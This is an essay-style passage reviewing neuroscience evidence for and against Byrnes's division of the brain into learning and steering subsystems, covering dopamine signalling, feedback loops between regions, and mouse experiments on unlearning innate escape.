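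| Serotonin | Raphe nuclei, along the midline of the brainstem | Nearly the whole brain | How long an animal will wait for a reward |
| Acetylcholine | Basal forebrain, two groups in the brainstem, and scattered cells inside the striatum | Cortex, hippocampus, thalamus and the striatum itself | How readily the cortex learns |

In Byrnes's model, dopamine and the other neuromodulators carry messages to the Learning Subsystem. Dopamine carries supervisory signals, and *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* describes neuromodulators such as acetylcholine as "special command signals" that adjust the learning algorithm's settings from moment to moment. Most of the cells that release these chemicals are in the brainstem, so by location they belong to the Steering Subsystem.

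The objection is that the firing of these neurons depends on what the animal has learned. Gary Aston-Jones and colleagues (1997) trained monkeys to respond to one visual cue and ignore another. When the researchers swapped the cues, the noradrenaline neurons soon began responding to the new target. Jeremiah Cohen and colleagues (2015) found that some serotonin neurons in mice respond to cues that predict reward. If the brainstem itself learned what these cues mean, that undermines Claim 2. If the cortex and striatum supplied the meanings, the Learning Subsystem helps produce the signals that are supposed to control it, which complicates Claim 3.

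### Reward prediction error

Dopamine is the best test because researchers know most about what its neurons compute. In the 1980s and 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded midbrain dopamine neurons in monkeys, and theorists recognised the pattern as a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Byrnes gives the formula in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*:

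Reward prediction error = (reward just now + value now) − previous value

"Value" means the total reward the animal expects from a given moment on. Suppose a light comes on shortly before a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1, and the monkey corrects its estimate by half of each error. The monkey doesn't expect the first drop, so the error is 1 and the light's value rises from 0 to 0.5. The second drop produces an error of 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. After many trials, the value is close to 1.

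| Moment | Reward just now | Value now | Previous value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First juice, before learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Light, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected juice, after learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive, after learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The dopamine neurons Schultz recorded matched the pattern in the last column. At first they fired when the monkey got juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, they fired at the light and stopped responding to the juice, and they paused if the juice did not come.

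In Byrnes's model, the reward is the only innate term on the right-hand side of the formula. The other two terms are learned values from a Thought Assessor in the striatum. His model therefore requires dopamine neurons to depend on learning, and the objection has force only if the learned part comes from the wrong place or the innate part is missing.

### Inputs that already mix reward and expectation

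In many models of the circuit, one brain area signalled the reward, another signalled the expected reward, and the dopamine neurons subtracted one from the other. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Distributed and mixed information in monosynaptic inputs to dopamine neurons*, tested this by recording in mice from neurons that connect directly to dopamine neurons. They labelled these input neurons with a modified rabies virus, which crosses a single synapse backwards, from a cell to the cells that send it signals. The virus made the input neurons sensitive to light, so the researchers could recognise them during recording by their response to a flash.

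The recordings covered seven input areas. Information about reward and expectation was spread across all of them, and single neurons often carried both. According to the summary in *Glutamate inputs send prediction error of reward but not negative value* (Amo, Uchida and Watabe-Uchida, 2023), many inputs already signalled part of the prediction error, while the dopamine neurons signalled a more complete version.

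Amo and colleagues then measured the total excitatory input to VTA dopamine neurons. They put a fluorescent glutamate sensor into these neurons in mice and trained the mice with odours that predicted water. When an odour signalled a higher probability of water, more glutamate arrived at the odour and less at the water. The glutamate signal dipped when expected water failed to come. The response to an odour that predicted water also shrank when an earlier odour predicted that odour.

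Nearly the whole error therefore seems to exist before the signal reaches the dopamine neurons. The exception was punishment, which increased the glutamate input but inhibited dopamine neurons in the same area, so inhibitory inputs must determine the response in that case. These results, from a preprint, are hard to reconcile with a 2017 review (abstract on a Stanford Health Care page), which concluded that dopamine neurons calculate the error themselves and don't "inherit it passively" from other regions.

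Neither version damages Claim 2 by itself, since under the model the striatum's predictions should turn up in brainstem cells. Removing part of the Learning Subsystem can help show where an expectation comes from. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports that rats' dopamine neurons normally fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward is missing, and that these responses fade as the rat learns the new arrangement. Firing changes that track the rat's expectations depend on the hippocampus, which under the model would hold at least some of the relevant knowledge.

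The mixture does make Claim 3 harder to check. Researchers have not identified a pathway that carries only the innate reward, so they can't cut it and see whether motivation disappears. According to *Minimal Circuit Model of Reward Prediction Error Computations*, which simulates the circuit with three inputs, it is still unclear whether the two excitatory inputs separately encode actual and expected reward.

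### Teaching signals without reward

Most dopamine neurons in the outer part of the VTA signal reward prediction error. Eshel, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*, found that in mice these cells all responded to reward along the same curve, scaled up or down. Dopamine signals vary more elsewhere in the midbrain. *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum form an anatomically distinct subclass* traced the inputs of dopamine neurons with different targets and found that most populations receive a similar set. Neurons projecting to the tail (back end) of the striatum were the exception, receiving relatively little input from the ventral striatum.

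Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) proposed a role for that group in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. Mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of overlapping tones, and went left or right for a reward depending on whether most of the tones were low or high. A fluorescent sensor showed that dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording. It barely responded to the reward and did not respond to the sound.

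The movement signal shrank as the mice learned, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning angle. It grew again when they replaced a familiar cue with white noise, although the mice were making the same movement. It did not change when they gave a larger or smaller reward than usual. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the signal is an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action.

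To test whether the signal drives learning, they triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain as mice made their choices. Over the session, the mice gradually began to favour choices on the opposite side. The stimulation didn't make them more likely to choose that side on the trials when it occurred, and in a separate test they neither sought nor avoided a place where they received it. So the dopamine strengthened a link between sound and action without making anything attractive.

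In a computer model, such a system is useless alone, because a learner that only repeats itself and starts by choosing at random keeps choosing at random. Combined with a second learner that follows reward, it speeds up learning once the choices become consistent, and eventually takes over. The results in mice are consistent with the model. Silencing the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training and began to matter once the mice were choosing correctly on more than about 65% of trials.

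In this arrangement, the repeating system learns from what the reward-following system does. The teaching signal depends on the difference between the predicted action and the action the mouse takes. By the time the signal can teach much, another part of the Learning Subsystem is choosing that action. The neurons that send the signal have their cell bodies in the brainstem, but the Learning Subsystem mostly determines the signal's content.

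This is compatible with Claim 3. Mice acquire the habit while pursuing water, so it originates in an innate drive, and a habit is arguably not a motive. But its connection to that drive can become very weak. Greenstreet and colleagues cite associations in the equivalent part of the primate striatum that last more than 100 days without any reward.

The same dopamine neurons may also signal threats. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit*, found that male mice need these neurons to learn that a cue predicts danger, but not to remember it afterwards or to learn that a cue predicts reward. Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses to threat in the same region of the same mice, and suggest that two genetically distinct groups of dopamine neurons carry the two signals. The threat signal fits Byrnes's view, since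 an air puff is an innate punishment.

Prediction errors about neutral events are harder to fit into his view. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in rats as they learned that one neutral cue follows another, before either was paired with reward. Dopamine in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues. Millard, Bearden and colleagues (2021), in *The prediction-error hypothesis of schizophrenia*, review experiments which suggest that this signal contributes to learning. Stimulating VTA dopamine neurons between two neutral events helps an animal connect them without making the first one valuable, and silencing the neurons weakens the connection.

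That calculation does not include an innate reward. Byrnes could appeal to an innate curiosity drive, but the brainstem would then need a signal that the cue was unexpected, and only a region that had learned the usual sequence could send one.

Differences among dopamine signals otherwise fit easily into the model, since Byrnes already proposes many Thought Assessors, each with its own correction. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* reports something similar in one part of the striatum, where dopamine matched the reward minus a prediction based on the visible stimulus alone, rather than one based on everything the animal knew. A single assessor would need a local error of that kind.

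### What the dopamine neurons store

Dopamine neurons also change with experience. In 2001 Mark Ungless and colleagues gave mice a single injection of cocaine and found a day later that the excitatory synapses onto their VTA dopamine neurons were stronger. The change was still present after five days but not after ten. Later work found a similar effect after acute stress. This looks like a mutable variable, because the trigger is fixed and, as far as anyone has shown, the synapses strengthen together.

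An experiment by Garret Stuber and colleagues (2008) comes closer to learning from scratch. As rats learned that an arbitrary cue predicted food, the excitatory synapses onto dopamine neurons in their brainstem strengthened, and blocking NMDA receptors in the VTA impaired the learning. But the strengthening faded while the rats still knew what the cue meant, so these synapses can't be the only place that stores the association. Dopamine neurons also rely on NMDA receptors to fire in bursts, so the drug may have weakened the teaching signal without erasing any memory in the VTA.

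Nobody has shown that the synapses for one cue strengthen separately from those for another. If they did, and the rat lost its knowledge of the first cue when researchers reversed the strengthening of only that cue's synapses, the VTA would meet all three conditions for a counterexample to Claim 2.

### Dopamine released without the cell bodies

The cell bodies of dopamine neurons don't fully control dopamine release. The neurons' fibres carry receptors for acetylcholine, and the striatum contains its own acetylcholine neurons. Sarah Threlfell and colleagues (2012) used slices of mouse striatum that didn't contain the dopamine cell bodies, and showed that making the acetylcholine neurons fire together triggers dopamine release directly from the dopamine fibres. Polina Kosillo and colleagues (2016) produced the same kind of release by stimulating fibres from the cortex. A signal from the cortex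 can thus release dopamine in the striatum through the acetylcholine neurons, without involving the brainstem.

Ali Mohebi and colleagues (2019) compared the firing of VTA dopamine neurons with dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens in rats performing the same task. Cues that announced a reward increased both, but release also rose and fell with how much reward the rats expected, while firing did not. Mohebi and colleagues propose that bursts from the midbrain drive learning, while local control of release affects how willing the animal is to work.

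If this result is right, it is the most damaging one for Byrnes in the literature on neuromodulators. Readiness to work for a reward is motivation by most definitions, and tissue on the learning side would be adjusting it. But there are reasons to withhold judgment. HyungGoo Kim and colleagues (2020) used virtual reality to separate expectation from prediction error. They found that slow rises in dopamine that look like expectation also appear in the firing of the cell bodies and fit a prediction error. Most of the direct evidence for local release comes from brain slices, and researchers disagree about how much dopamine it contributes in a moving animal.

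Even if local release is common, it may only act on desires the animal already has, in which case Claim 3 would still hold. For example, an expectation of water makes a thirsty rat work harder, but the water matters to the rat because it is thirsty.

### The thalamus and the pallidum

Two larger structures, the thalamus and the pallidum, are also hard to assign to either subsystem. The thalamus, in the middle of the brain, passes signals from every sense except smell to the cortex. The pallidum lies beneath the striatum and receives much of its output. The original version of *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* put both in the Learning Subsystem, which it estimated to be 96% of the human brain. In July 2024 Byrnes took them out and lowered the figure to "more than 90%".

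Byrnes made the change because he had assigned the whole telencephalon, the outermost division of the embryonic forebrain, to learning. The neuroanatomist Larry Swanson divides it into cortex, striatum and pallidum. Byrnes still thinks the cortex and striatum learn from scratch, but he now regards parts of the pallidum as an extension of the brainstem's arousal system. Other parts of the pallidum could belong to either subsystem, depending on "judgment calls" about where a learning algorithm's inputs and outputs begin. He thinks one of the thalamus's main functions is to form part of the cortex's algorithm, but it also does other things, and he did not want to claim too much.

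In Swanson's scheme, the pallidum includes much of the basal forebrain, which holds the acetylcholine neurons that supply the cortex. Before 2024, the model placed these neurons in the Learning Subsystem, which therefore contained a main source of its own command signals. Removing them made the model more consistent.

The ventral pallidum is hard to assign to either subsystem. Stimulating different cell types there makes a mouse approach or avoid something, as expected of a steering circuit. But in rats, some of its neurons fire less for a sweet drink when the previous drink led the rat to expect it, which resembles a reward prediction error. The ventral pallidum also sends excitatory fibres to the dopamine neurons. A region that receives predictions from the striatum and passes on an error could be the last stage of a learning algorithm or the first stage of the reward system.

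Byrnes's 2024 change mostly refines a sound idea rather than moving the line just to fit the latest finding. He kept the same criterion, whether a region learns from scratch, and stopped using the region's embryonic origin as a shortcut for applying it. The change also narrowed his claim, which people trying to rescue a theory don't usually do. But he cites no experiment showing that the parts he moved work without learning. He has also considered moving the medial amygdala, and both moves take a doubtful region out of the Learning Subsystem, making Claim 1 true again of what remains.

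Reassigning a region from one subsystem to the other is more convincing if it predicts something that nobody has yet checked. If parts of the pallidum extend the arousal system, they should wake the cortex of a newborn animal, and should still do so in an adult whose pallidum has never been able to strengthen a synapse. Byrnes has made no such prediction for the thalamus, which now has no stated place in either subsystem. If he keeps the cortex, striatum and cerebellum where they are, reassignments like these affect only a few per cent of the brain, so they can't save Claim 1 from a large failure.

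### A line between two parts

Byrnes has a simpler defence for the neuromodulators. A signal line connecting two parts of a machine need not belong to either part, just as the cable between a keyboard and a computer belongs to neither. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether a dopamine neuron is part of the learning or the steering subsystem, because it receives values from one and rewards from the other and transmits the difference.

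Mixed inputs are compatible with the defence, because a line can carry a mixture of signals. Subtraction in the dopamine neurons, if they do any, is also compatible, since subtracting by a fixed rule stores nothing about the world. The shared curve that Eshel and colleagues found is what such a rule would produce. Cocaine and stress seem to strengthen or weaken the signal, but the neurons can still act as a line when its strength changes.

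The action prediction error fits less well, because the signal seems to run mainly from one part of the Learning Subsystem to another. In a footnote, Byrnes says that when one part of the cortex supervises another, he counts the signal as part of the cortex's architecture, much as engineers don't describe one layer of a neural network as an outside source of data for the next. By that rule, the dopamine neurons serving the tail of the striatum belong largely to the learner's architecture, wherever their cell bodies are. "The brainstem" is then no longer an accurate name for what lies outside the Learning Subsystem, but the distinction between learned content and innate reward still holds.

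Local release is the hardest finding for the defence to explain, because if dopamine axons only relay signals from their cell bodies, stimulating their far ends shouldn't release dopamine. To test whether dopamine released this way can drive learning, researchers could silence a rat's dopamine cell bodies, let a lever press activate the acetylcholine neurons in its striatum, and see whether the rat keeps pressing. If it did, the Learning Subsystem could reward itself, and Byrnes would have to explain what normally stops it from doing so.

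## Can two parts be told apart when they are wired in loops?

Describing dopamine neurons as a line between two parts of the brain assumes that the two parts are distinct. Some neuroscientists doubt this, because nearly every region gets signals back from the regions it acts on. Their objection applies mainly to Claim 3, which traces motivation "ultimately" to the Steering Subsystem, because a loop has no starting point. It also applies to Claim 2, because learned information appears in the brainstem.

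### Two loops, connection by connection

One loop begins with neurons in the cortex that excite cells in the striatum. These cells inhibit the inner part of the pallidum, whose neurons normally fire constantly and inhibit parts of the thalamus. Inhibiting the pallidum therefore lets the thalamus excite the cortex, often in the same frontal area where the loop began. Other striatal cells act through the outer pallidum and the subthalamic nucleus, a small cluster beneath the thalamus, and have the opposite effect. In 1986 Garrett Alexander, Mahlon DeLong and Peter Strick proposed that at least five such loops run side by side, including one for moving the limbs and one for moving the eyes.

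The loop narrows sharply after the striatum. Dorothy Oorschot (1996) counted about 2.8 million neurons in the striatum on one side of a rat's brain, but fewer than 30,000 in the two nuclei that carry its output onward. One is the inner pallidum. The other, the reticular part of the substantia nigra, does much the same job but lies next to the dopamine cells in the midbrain, so a loop that starts and ends in the Learning Subsystem passes through the brainstem.

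A second loop connects the prefrontal cortex with the amygdala, hypothalamus and brainstem. The medial prefrontal cortex and the basolateral amygdala send signals to each other, and *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that the prefrontal signals can strengthen or weaken the amygdala's responses, depending on context. According to Petrovich, the lateral hypothalamus receives inhibitory fibres from the central amygdala, and probably excitatory fibres from the basolateral amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex. The central amygdala and lateral hypothalamus both exchange signals with the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem area that relays information about pain. *Non-human contributions to personality neuroscience* reports that the periaqueductal grey, the midbrain region that helps a young finch learn its tutor's song, is also connected to the hypothalamus and amygdala.

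Signals return to the cortex by several routes. *The embodied brain* reports at least four pathways between hypothalamus and cortex, which run through the basal forebrain and amygdala, the brainstem, and the thalamus. In primates, the hypothalamus sends fibres to the orbital, medial and lateral parts of the prefrontal cortex, and the orbital and medial parts send fibres back.

Return connections can outnumber the connections that carry signals forward. The best counts come from the part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. Murray Sherman and Ray Guillery estimated that in cats the retina supplies only 5 to 10% of the synapses on the relay cells there, while the visual cortex supplies about 30% and the brainstem a similar share. Yet the relay cells respond to light much as retinal cells do, so the number of synapses is a poor guide to how much influence a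 connection has.

Few of the neurons that send input to the cortex lie below it. Nikola Markov and colleagues (2011) injected eight areas of macaque cortex with a tracer that travels backwards along nerve fibres, and counted the cells it reached. About 80% were in the same area as the injection, 15% in neighbouring areas, 3% in more distant cortex and just over 1% below the cortex.

### Pessoa's entangled brain

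In *The Entangled Brain* (2022), Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist at the University of Maryland, argues from connections like these that brain functions come from networks that cut across the cortex and the regions beneath it, not from separate areas. In an essay of the same name for the magazine *Aeon*, he describes this as still a minority view.

Pessoa's argument begins with wiring. In macaques, about 60% of pairs of cortical regions are directly connected, and the rest can communicate through other regions. This premise is empirical and well supported, although the 60% includes weak connections. He also points out that activity in distant regions often rises and falls together, even when no fibres run directly between them. This is empirical too, but two regions can be active together because a third drives both.

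He concludes from these findings that a function belongs to a network rather than to a region. The networks overlap, and they form and dissolve as the situation changes. Experiments can show that one region contributes to many abilities, but whether to attribute a function to the region or to the network is partly a choice about how to describe the brain.

Pessoa concludes that emotion and cognition do not occupy separate parts of the brain. John, Bullock and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomy and computational modeling of networks underlying cognitive-emotional interaction*, similarly argue that the connections between "cognitive" and "emotional" areas do not look like a contest between the two. This is a strong objection to the triune brain, but Byrnes does not separate emotion from cognition either, since in his model a feeling such as shame needs both learned concepts and an innate reaction.

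Pessoa's claim that causation in the brain is circular is a bigger problem for Byrnes's model. His main example is fear extinction, in which an animal gradually stops fearing a light that no longer comes before a shock. On the older account, the amygdala produces the fear, using information from the thalamus and hippocampus, until the medial prefrontal cortex suppresses it. But the basolateral amygdala also sends signals to the medial prefrontal cortex, so neither region is simply upstream of the other. Pessoa's post *Emergence in the brain, Part I* argues that researchers could study every region in such a circuit separately and still not work out what the circuit does.

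Pessoa's favourite comparison for the brain is a flock of starlings, which no single bird directs. If the brain works the same way, the question of which part steers may have no answer. However, fear extinction is a poor test of Byrnes's division, because it involves a loop between the basolateral amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, and he places both in the Learning Subsystem. A loop between the cortex and the hypothalamus would be a better test, because it would connect the two subsystems.

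### Decisions all over the mouse brain

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of European and US neuroscience groups, looked for signs of a single decision across the whole mouse brain. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, report recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. Their 699 probes covered 279 brain areas and picked up 621,733 units. Many of these mixed signals from several neurons, but the researchers could confidently identify 75,708 as single neurons.

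Each mouse saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Correct turns earned water, and mistakes brought a burst of noise and a short wait. The pattern was sometimes faint or missing. In some stretches of trials it appeared on the left 80% of the time, and in others on the right 80% of the time. The mice got no cue when the odds changed.

Signals about the pattern appeared first in the visual thalamus and visual cortex, and reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain later. Information about the coming choice was much more widespread. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, the activity of about 4% of neurons depended on which way the mouse was about to turn it, compared with 0.5% that responded to which side the pattern was on. Some of the strongest choice signals were in the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum. The researchers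 could also read the choice from activity in one area of the hypothalamus, and could tell rewarded trials from mistakes using activity in nearly any region.

The reward result is hard to interpret because mice lick when they get water. In many areas, activity after a reward rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the licking, so much of it may reflect movement rather than how good the water was. The choice signals came before the wheel moved, so they can't be sensations caused by moving it. But a region could carry a copy of the command to turn without helping to make the decision. Meshulam and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which silencing regions with decision-related activity had little effect on behaviour. Their own recordings rule out the idea that only a few brain systems take part, but can't show what each system contributes.

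Signals can be widespread in one task while some of the computation remains local in another. Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, trained male mice to judge tones while the rewards for each answer changed. The auditory cortex represented the sound regardless of which answer earned more reward, and the secondary motor cortex represented the choice.

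### Expectations in the hindbrain

A mouse that sees no pattern can still beat chance by guessing the side where patterns have recently appeared. Mice got 58.7% of these trials right. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, searched the same recordings for the mice's expectation about the side in roughly the half-second before each trial, while the mice held the wheel still. They found it in 73 of 242 regions, whereas chance alone would produce about 12 at their threshold. In a stricter analysis that added images of activity in the cortex, they found it in 58 regions.

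The regions included the visual thalamus, visual and motor cortex, and a nucleus in the hindbrain that helps control movement. The expectation is therefore present at every level, from the first stages of vision to the last stages of action. The mouse's posture could partly explain it, since the researchers could predict the expectation from video in 38% of the sessions they checked. When they removed the part they could predict from video, the neurons still carried the remainder of the expectation.

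Findling and colleagues then used a method called Granger analysis to test whether the expectation in one region helped predict its later value in another. Information seemed to travel in both directions between the cortex and the regions below it, and the apparent connections formed more closed loops than expected by chance. But because the method measures prediction, one region could appear to influence another when a third sends both the same signal at different delays. In their commentary *Unraveling the entangled brain*, Shaul Druckmann and Nicole Rust call for theories that can separate dependence from causation in systems like this.

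These results look worst for Claim 2, because the hindbrain carries an expectation that a mouse could form only from experience. But the hindbrain may receive this expectation from elsewhere, just as hunger neurons may receive predictions about food. Even if the hindbrain stored the expectation itself, that need not involve much learning. Findling and colleagues found that the mice's behaviour was best explained by a running average of their own last five or six choices. This average is a single number for how far recent turns have leaned to one side, so it fits Byrnes's idea of a mutable variable.

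Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues trained mice to report changes in an ambiguous image (*Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, 2024). After training, small groups of neurons in most brain areas, including the midbrain, began to add up evidence for a change. Researchers could test whether the midbrain itself had learned to do this by silencing the cortex, striatum and cerebellum in trained mice and checking whether midbrain neurons still added up the evidence.

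### When does a system have separable parts?

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, gave a useful answer in 1962. He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger or faster than those between them. His example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, but the rooms take days to reach the same temperature.

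In this invented example, four equal tanks of water are connected in a ring, with pipes joining A to B, B to D, D to C, and C to A. Each minute, water flows through every pipe from the fuller tank to the emptier one. The amount is the difference in their levels multiplied by the pipe's coupling strength. Tank A starts at 100 and the others are empty.

The A–B and C–D pipes have a coupling strength of 0.25 in both versions. The A–C and B–D pipes have a strength of 0.01 in the separable version and 0.25 in the inseparable version.

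| Minute | Separable: A, B, C, D | Inseparable: A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 74, 25, 1, 0 | 50, 25, 25, 0 |
| 2 | 61, 37, 1.5, 0.5 | 37.5, 25, 25, 12.5 |
| 5 | 49, 46.2, 2.5, 2.3 | 26.6, 25, 25, 23.4 |

In the separable version, A and B are almost level after five minutes and still hold 95% of the water. The gap between the two pairs takes about 34 minutes to halve. Someone could predict A and B over the next minute almost correctly while ignoring C and D. To predict the longer run, they would need only the total in each pair.

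In the inseparable version, B and C have the same level at every step. The flow gives no more reason to pair A with B than with C, so any line between two halves is arbitrary. Both versions are rings with two-way connections, so whether a system has parts depends on the relative strength of its connections, not on loops alone.

Markov's counts make an area of cortex look more separable, since most of its input comes from nearby. *Entropy and the Brain* also describes work that found some sets of brain regions interact more strongly with each other than with the rest of the brain. But counts of fibres can mislead, as they do in the visual thalamus, and small groups of dopamine cells influence learning across the striatum.

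Grouping brain regions by how strongly they are coupled would not necessarily reproduce Byrnes's border. It would probably put the thalamus with the cortex, and might put the central amygdala with the lateral hypothalamus and parabrachial nucleus. So the brain could be nearly decomposable without dividing into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem.

### A thermostat and a room

A thermostat and a room also form a loop. The thermostat switches the heater on and off in response to the room's temperature, and the heater changes that temperature. It makes little sense to ask which change came first, yet it is easy to tell what each part does. Turning the dial from 20 to 22 degrees makes the room settle at 22. If the dial is left at 20, opening a window makes the heater run longer but doesn't change the target.

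In *Not Every Thing Must Go*, Boone, Van Rooy and De Brigard make this kind of reply to Pessoa with an example from the hypothalamus. When the body cools, signals from temperature sensors reach the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. It releases a pathway to the spinal cord from inhibition, and the muscles shiver. Shivering produces heat, the sensors detect the warmth, and the inhibition returns. Researchers worked out this loop by finding out what each part does.

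Boone and colleagues also object to Pessoa's test for whether a circuit has separable functions, which they take to be whether researchers can predict the whole from its parts. A mechanic may be unable to predict how a worn part will affect a car, but can still explain the fault by what each part does. They expect researchers to be able to explain the circuit between the prefrontal cortex and amygdala in the same way. They admit it is an open question whether neuroscientists can find the right concepts to connect small circuits with complex behaviour.

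Shivering shows that the hypothalamus has parts, but Byrnes also needs to separate the hypothalamus from the cortex. The Dead Sea salt experiment comes closer to doing this. Depleting the rats of sodium resembles turning the dial, because it changed what they wanted but not what they knew about the salt lever.

The thermostat reply holds as long as each part keeps its own rule when the other part changes. Suppose the dial drifted towards whatever temperature the room had recently been. Leaving a window open for a week would then lower the target, so the setting would depend partly on the room. Some steering circuits do drift in this way, as the lasting effects of fasting and of winning fights show. So far, each of these changes looks like a shift in a single setting, and researchers can therefore still describe the circuit's rule without knowing everything the animal has learned.

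### Three kinds of separation

Two brain regions can be separate in wiring, with few connections between them, in activity, with each carrying different information, or in origin, with the genome setting up one and learning setting up the other. Anatomy and the mouse recordings count against a clean separation by wiring or activity, but *Two subsystems* divides the brain by origin, according to which parts learn from scratch.

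Byrnes's model even requires that the two parts not be separate in the other two ways. If Thought Assessors could not exchange predictions and corrections with the hypothalamus and brainstem, the person in his example could not come to want the cake.

A program that learns to play a game also has two parts wired in a loop. A programmer writes the scoring rule, and training sets the network's weights. The network's moves affect the score and the score changes the weights, thousands of times a second. Someone who recorded every number in the running program would find traces of the score throughout the network, and traces of the network's choices in the score. The two parts could still be told apart, because a person wrote the scoring rule and only the network learned.

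Loops can threaten this separation if they cause lasting changes in the steering side. The cerebellum appears to train the vestibular nuclei, and the cortex helps train reflexes in the spinal cord. In the game program, this would be like letting the network edit the scoring rule. The rule would still be largely the programmer's work if the network adjusted one number, but not if it rewrote many lines.

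A loop can also make it unclear which side a function belongs to. Byrnes conceded this about curiosity. Pessoa's argument is strongest in such cases, because neither part would have the function without interacting with the other. Claim 3 can still hold if there are a few such cases, but if most human motives worked this way, saying that they come from the Steering Subsystem would explain very little.

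To measure how much experience has changed the scoring rule, researchers would need to raise genetically identical animals with very different experiences and then compare the connections in the hypothalamus, because neither a wiring diagram nor a map of activity can show this. If the animals differed only in the strength of a few whole pathways, the genome would still determine most of the rule. If thousands of individual connections differed, and reversing those differences changed what the animals wanted, the border between the two subsystems would no longer separate the innate from the learned.

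## Can the cortex overrule innate reactions?

A mouse can learn to ignore a shadow that once sent it running, and a hungry person can refuse food. Both require the cortex to influence the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes's model allows this, since Thought Assessors constantly send predictions down to innate circuits. But in the model, the cortex can overrule a reaction only through learned links (Claim 4), and the wish to suppress the reaction has to come ultimately from the Steering Subsystem (Claim 3).

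### Learning that a shadow is harmless

A mouse's innate flight from a dark shape overhead depends on the superior colliculus and the periaqueductal grey, which can trigger it without the forebrain. *Overwriting an instinct* (Mederos, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) investigates how mice learn to stop fleeing.

Mice that can run to a shelter often keep doing so for several sessions, however many harmless shadows they see. The researchers therefore put a barrier between each mouse and its shelter, and showed it shadows that started faint and became darker. When they then removed the barrier and presented six to ten shadows at full contrast, mice with normally working brains rarely ran.

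The researchers suspected a group of higher visual areas, which lie beside the primary visual cortex and combine information about what a mouse sees and what it is doing. These areas send fibres to the superior colliculus and the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a cluster of mostly inhibitory neurons next to the thalamus. The vLGN also receives signals from the eye and can block escape by inhibiting the superior colliculus. The team used light to silence different parts of this circuit at different times.

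| Silenced part | Timing | Mice | Behaviour in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher visual areas | During learning | 7 | Still fled |
| Higher visual areas | After learning | 8 | Rarely fled |
| Fibres from higher visual areas to the vLGN | During learning | 11 | Still fled |
| Fibres from higher visual areas to the superior colliculus | During learning | 6 | Rarely fled |
| Fibres from primary visual cortex to the vLGN | During learning | 7 | Rarely fled |
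| Inhibitory neurons of the vLGN | After learning | 9 | Fled again |

Silencing the higher visual areas in untrained mice did not change their escapes. The mice needed these areas to learn to suppress the innate reaction, but not to produce it or to keep suppressing it after learning.

The last row suggests that the vLGN stores what the mice learned, but silencing this region makes even untrained mice more fearful. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior by the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus* (2021), found that suppressing it raised the chance of escape from a faint shadow from 37% to 82%. Mederos and colleagues therefore studied only the vLGN cells that receive fibres from the higher visual areas. Activating these cells stopped six untrained mice from fleeing. Destroying them before training impaired learning, whereas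 destroying the more numerous cells supplied by the primary visual cortex had no effect.

The team also followed 520 vLGN cells in nine mice during learning. The response to the shadow grew in 29% of the cells, shrank in 13% and stayed the same in the rest. Most of the cells excited by the higher visual areas responded more strongly after learning. In separate recordings, the increase remained when the team switched off input from those areas.

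Before learning, other inhibitory neurons seem to restrain these vLGN cells. Endocannabinoids, the body's own cannabis-like chemicals, reduce this inhibition by making nerve endings release less GABA. In brain slices, vLGN cells from trained mice received inhibitory signals less often than those from untrained mice, but the signals were equally strong. Blocking endocannabinoid production in the vLGN prevented learning without changing how readily untrained mice fled. With less inhibition, the vLGN cells respond more strongly to the shadow and inhibit the superior colliculus, and the mouse stays where it is.

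### A memory below the cortex

Newton Sabino Canteras, an anatomist at the University of São Paulo who was not involved in the study, called the location "quite surprising" in The Transmitter's *Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses*. Researchers usually look for fear memories in regions such as the hippocampus, amygdala and prefrontal cortex. For Claim 2, the result provides good evidence of where the change is stored, which most of the hypothalamic experiments lack.

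However, it isn't obvious which subsystem the vLGN belongs to. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* says only that the thalamus is "not 100%" learning from scratch, and it doesn't list the vLGN. Despite its name, the vLGN is in the prethalamus, not the thalamus. Inhibitory cells in the prethalamus control several instinctive behaviours, so the vLGN fits most naturally in the Steering Subsystem. The cortex would then be training part of the Steering Subsystem, as it trains reflexes in the spinal cord.

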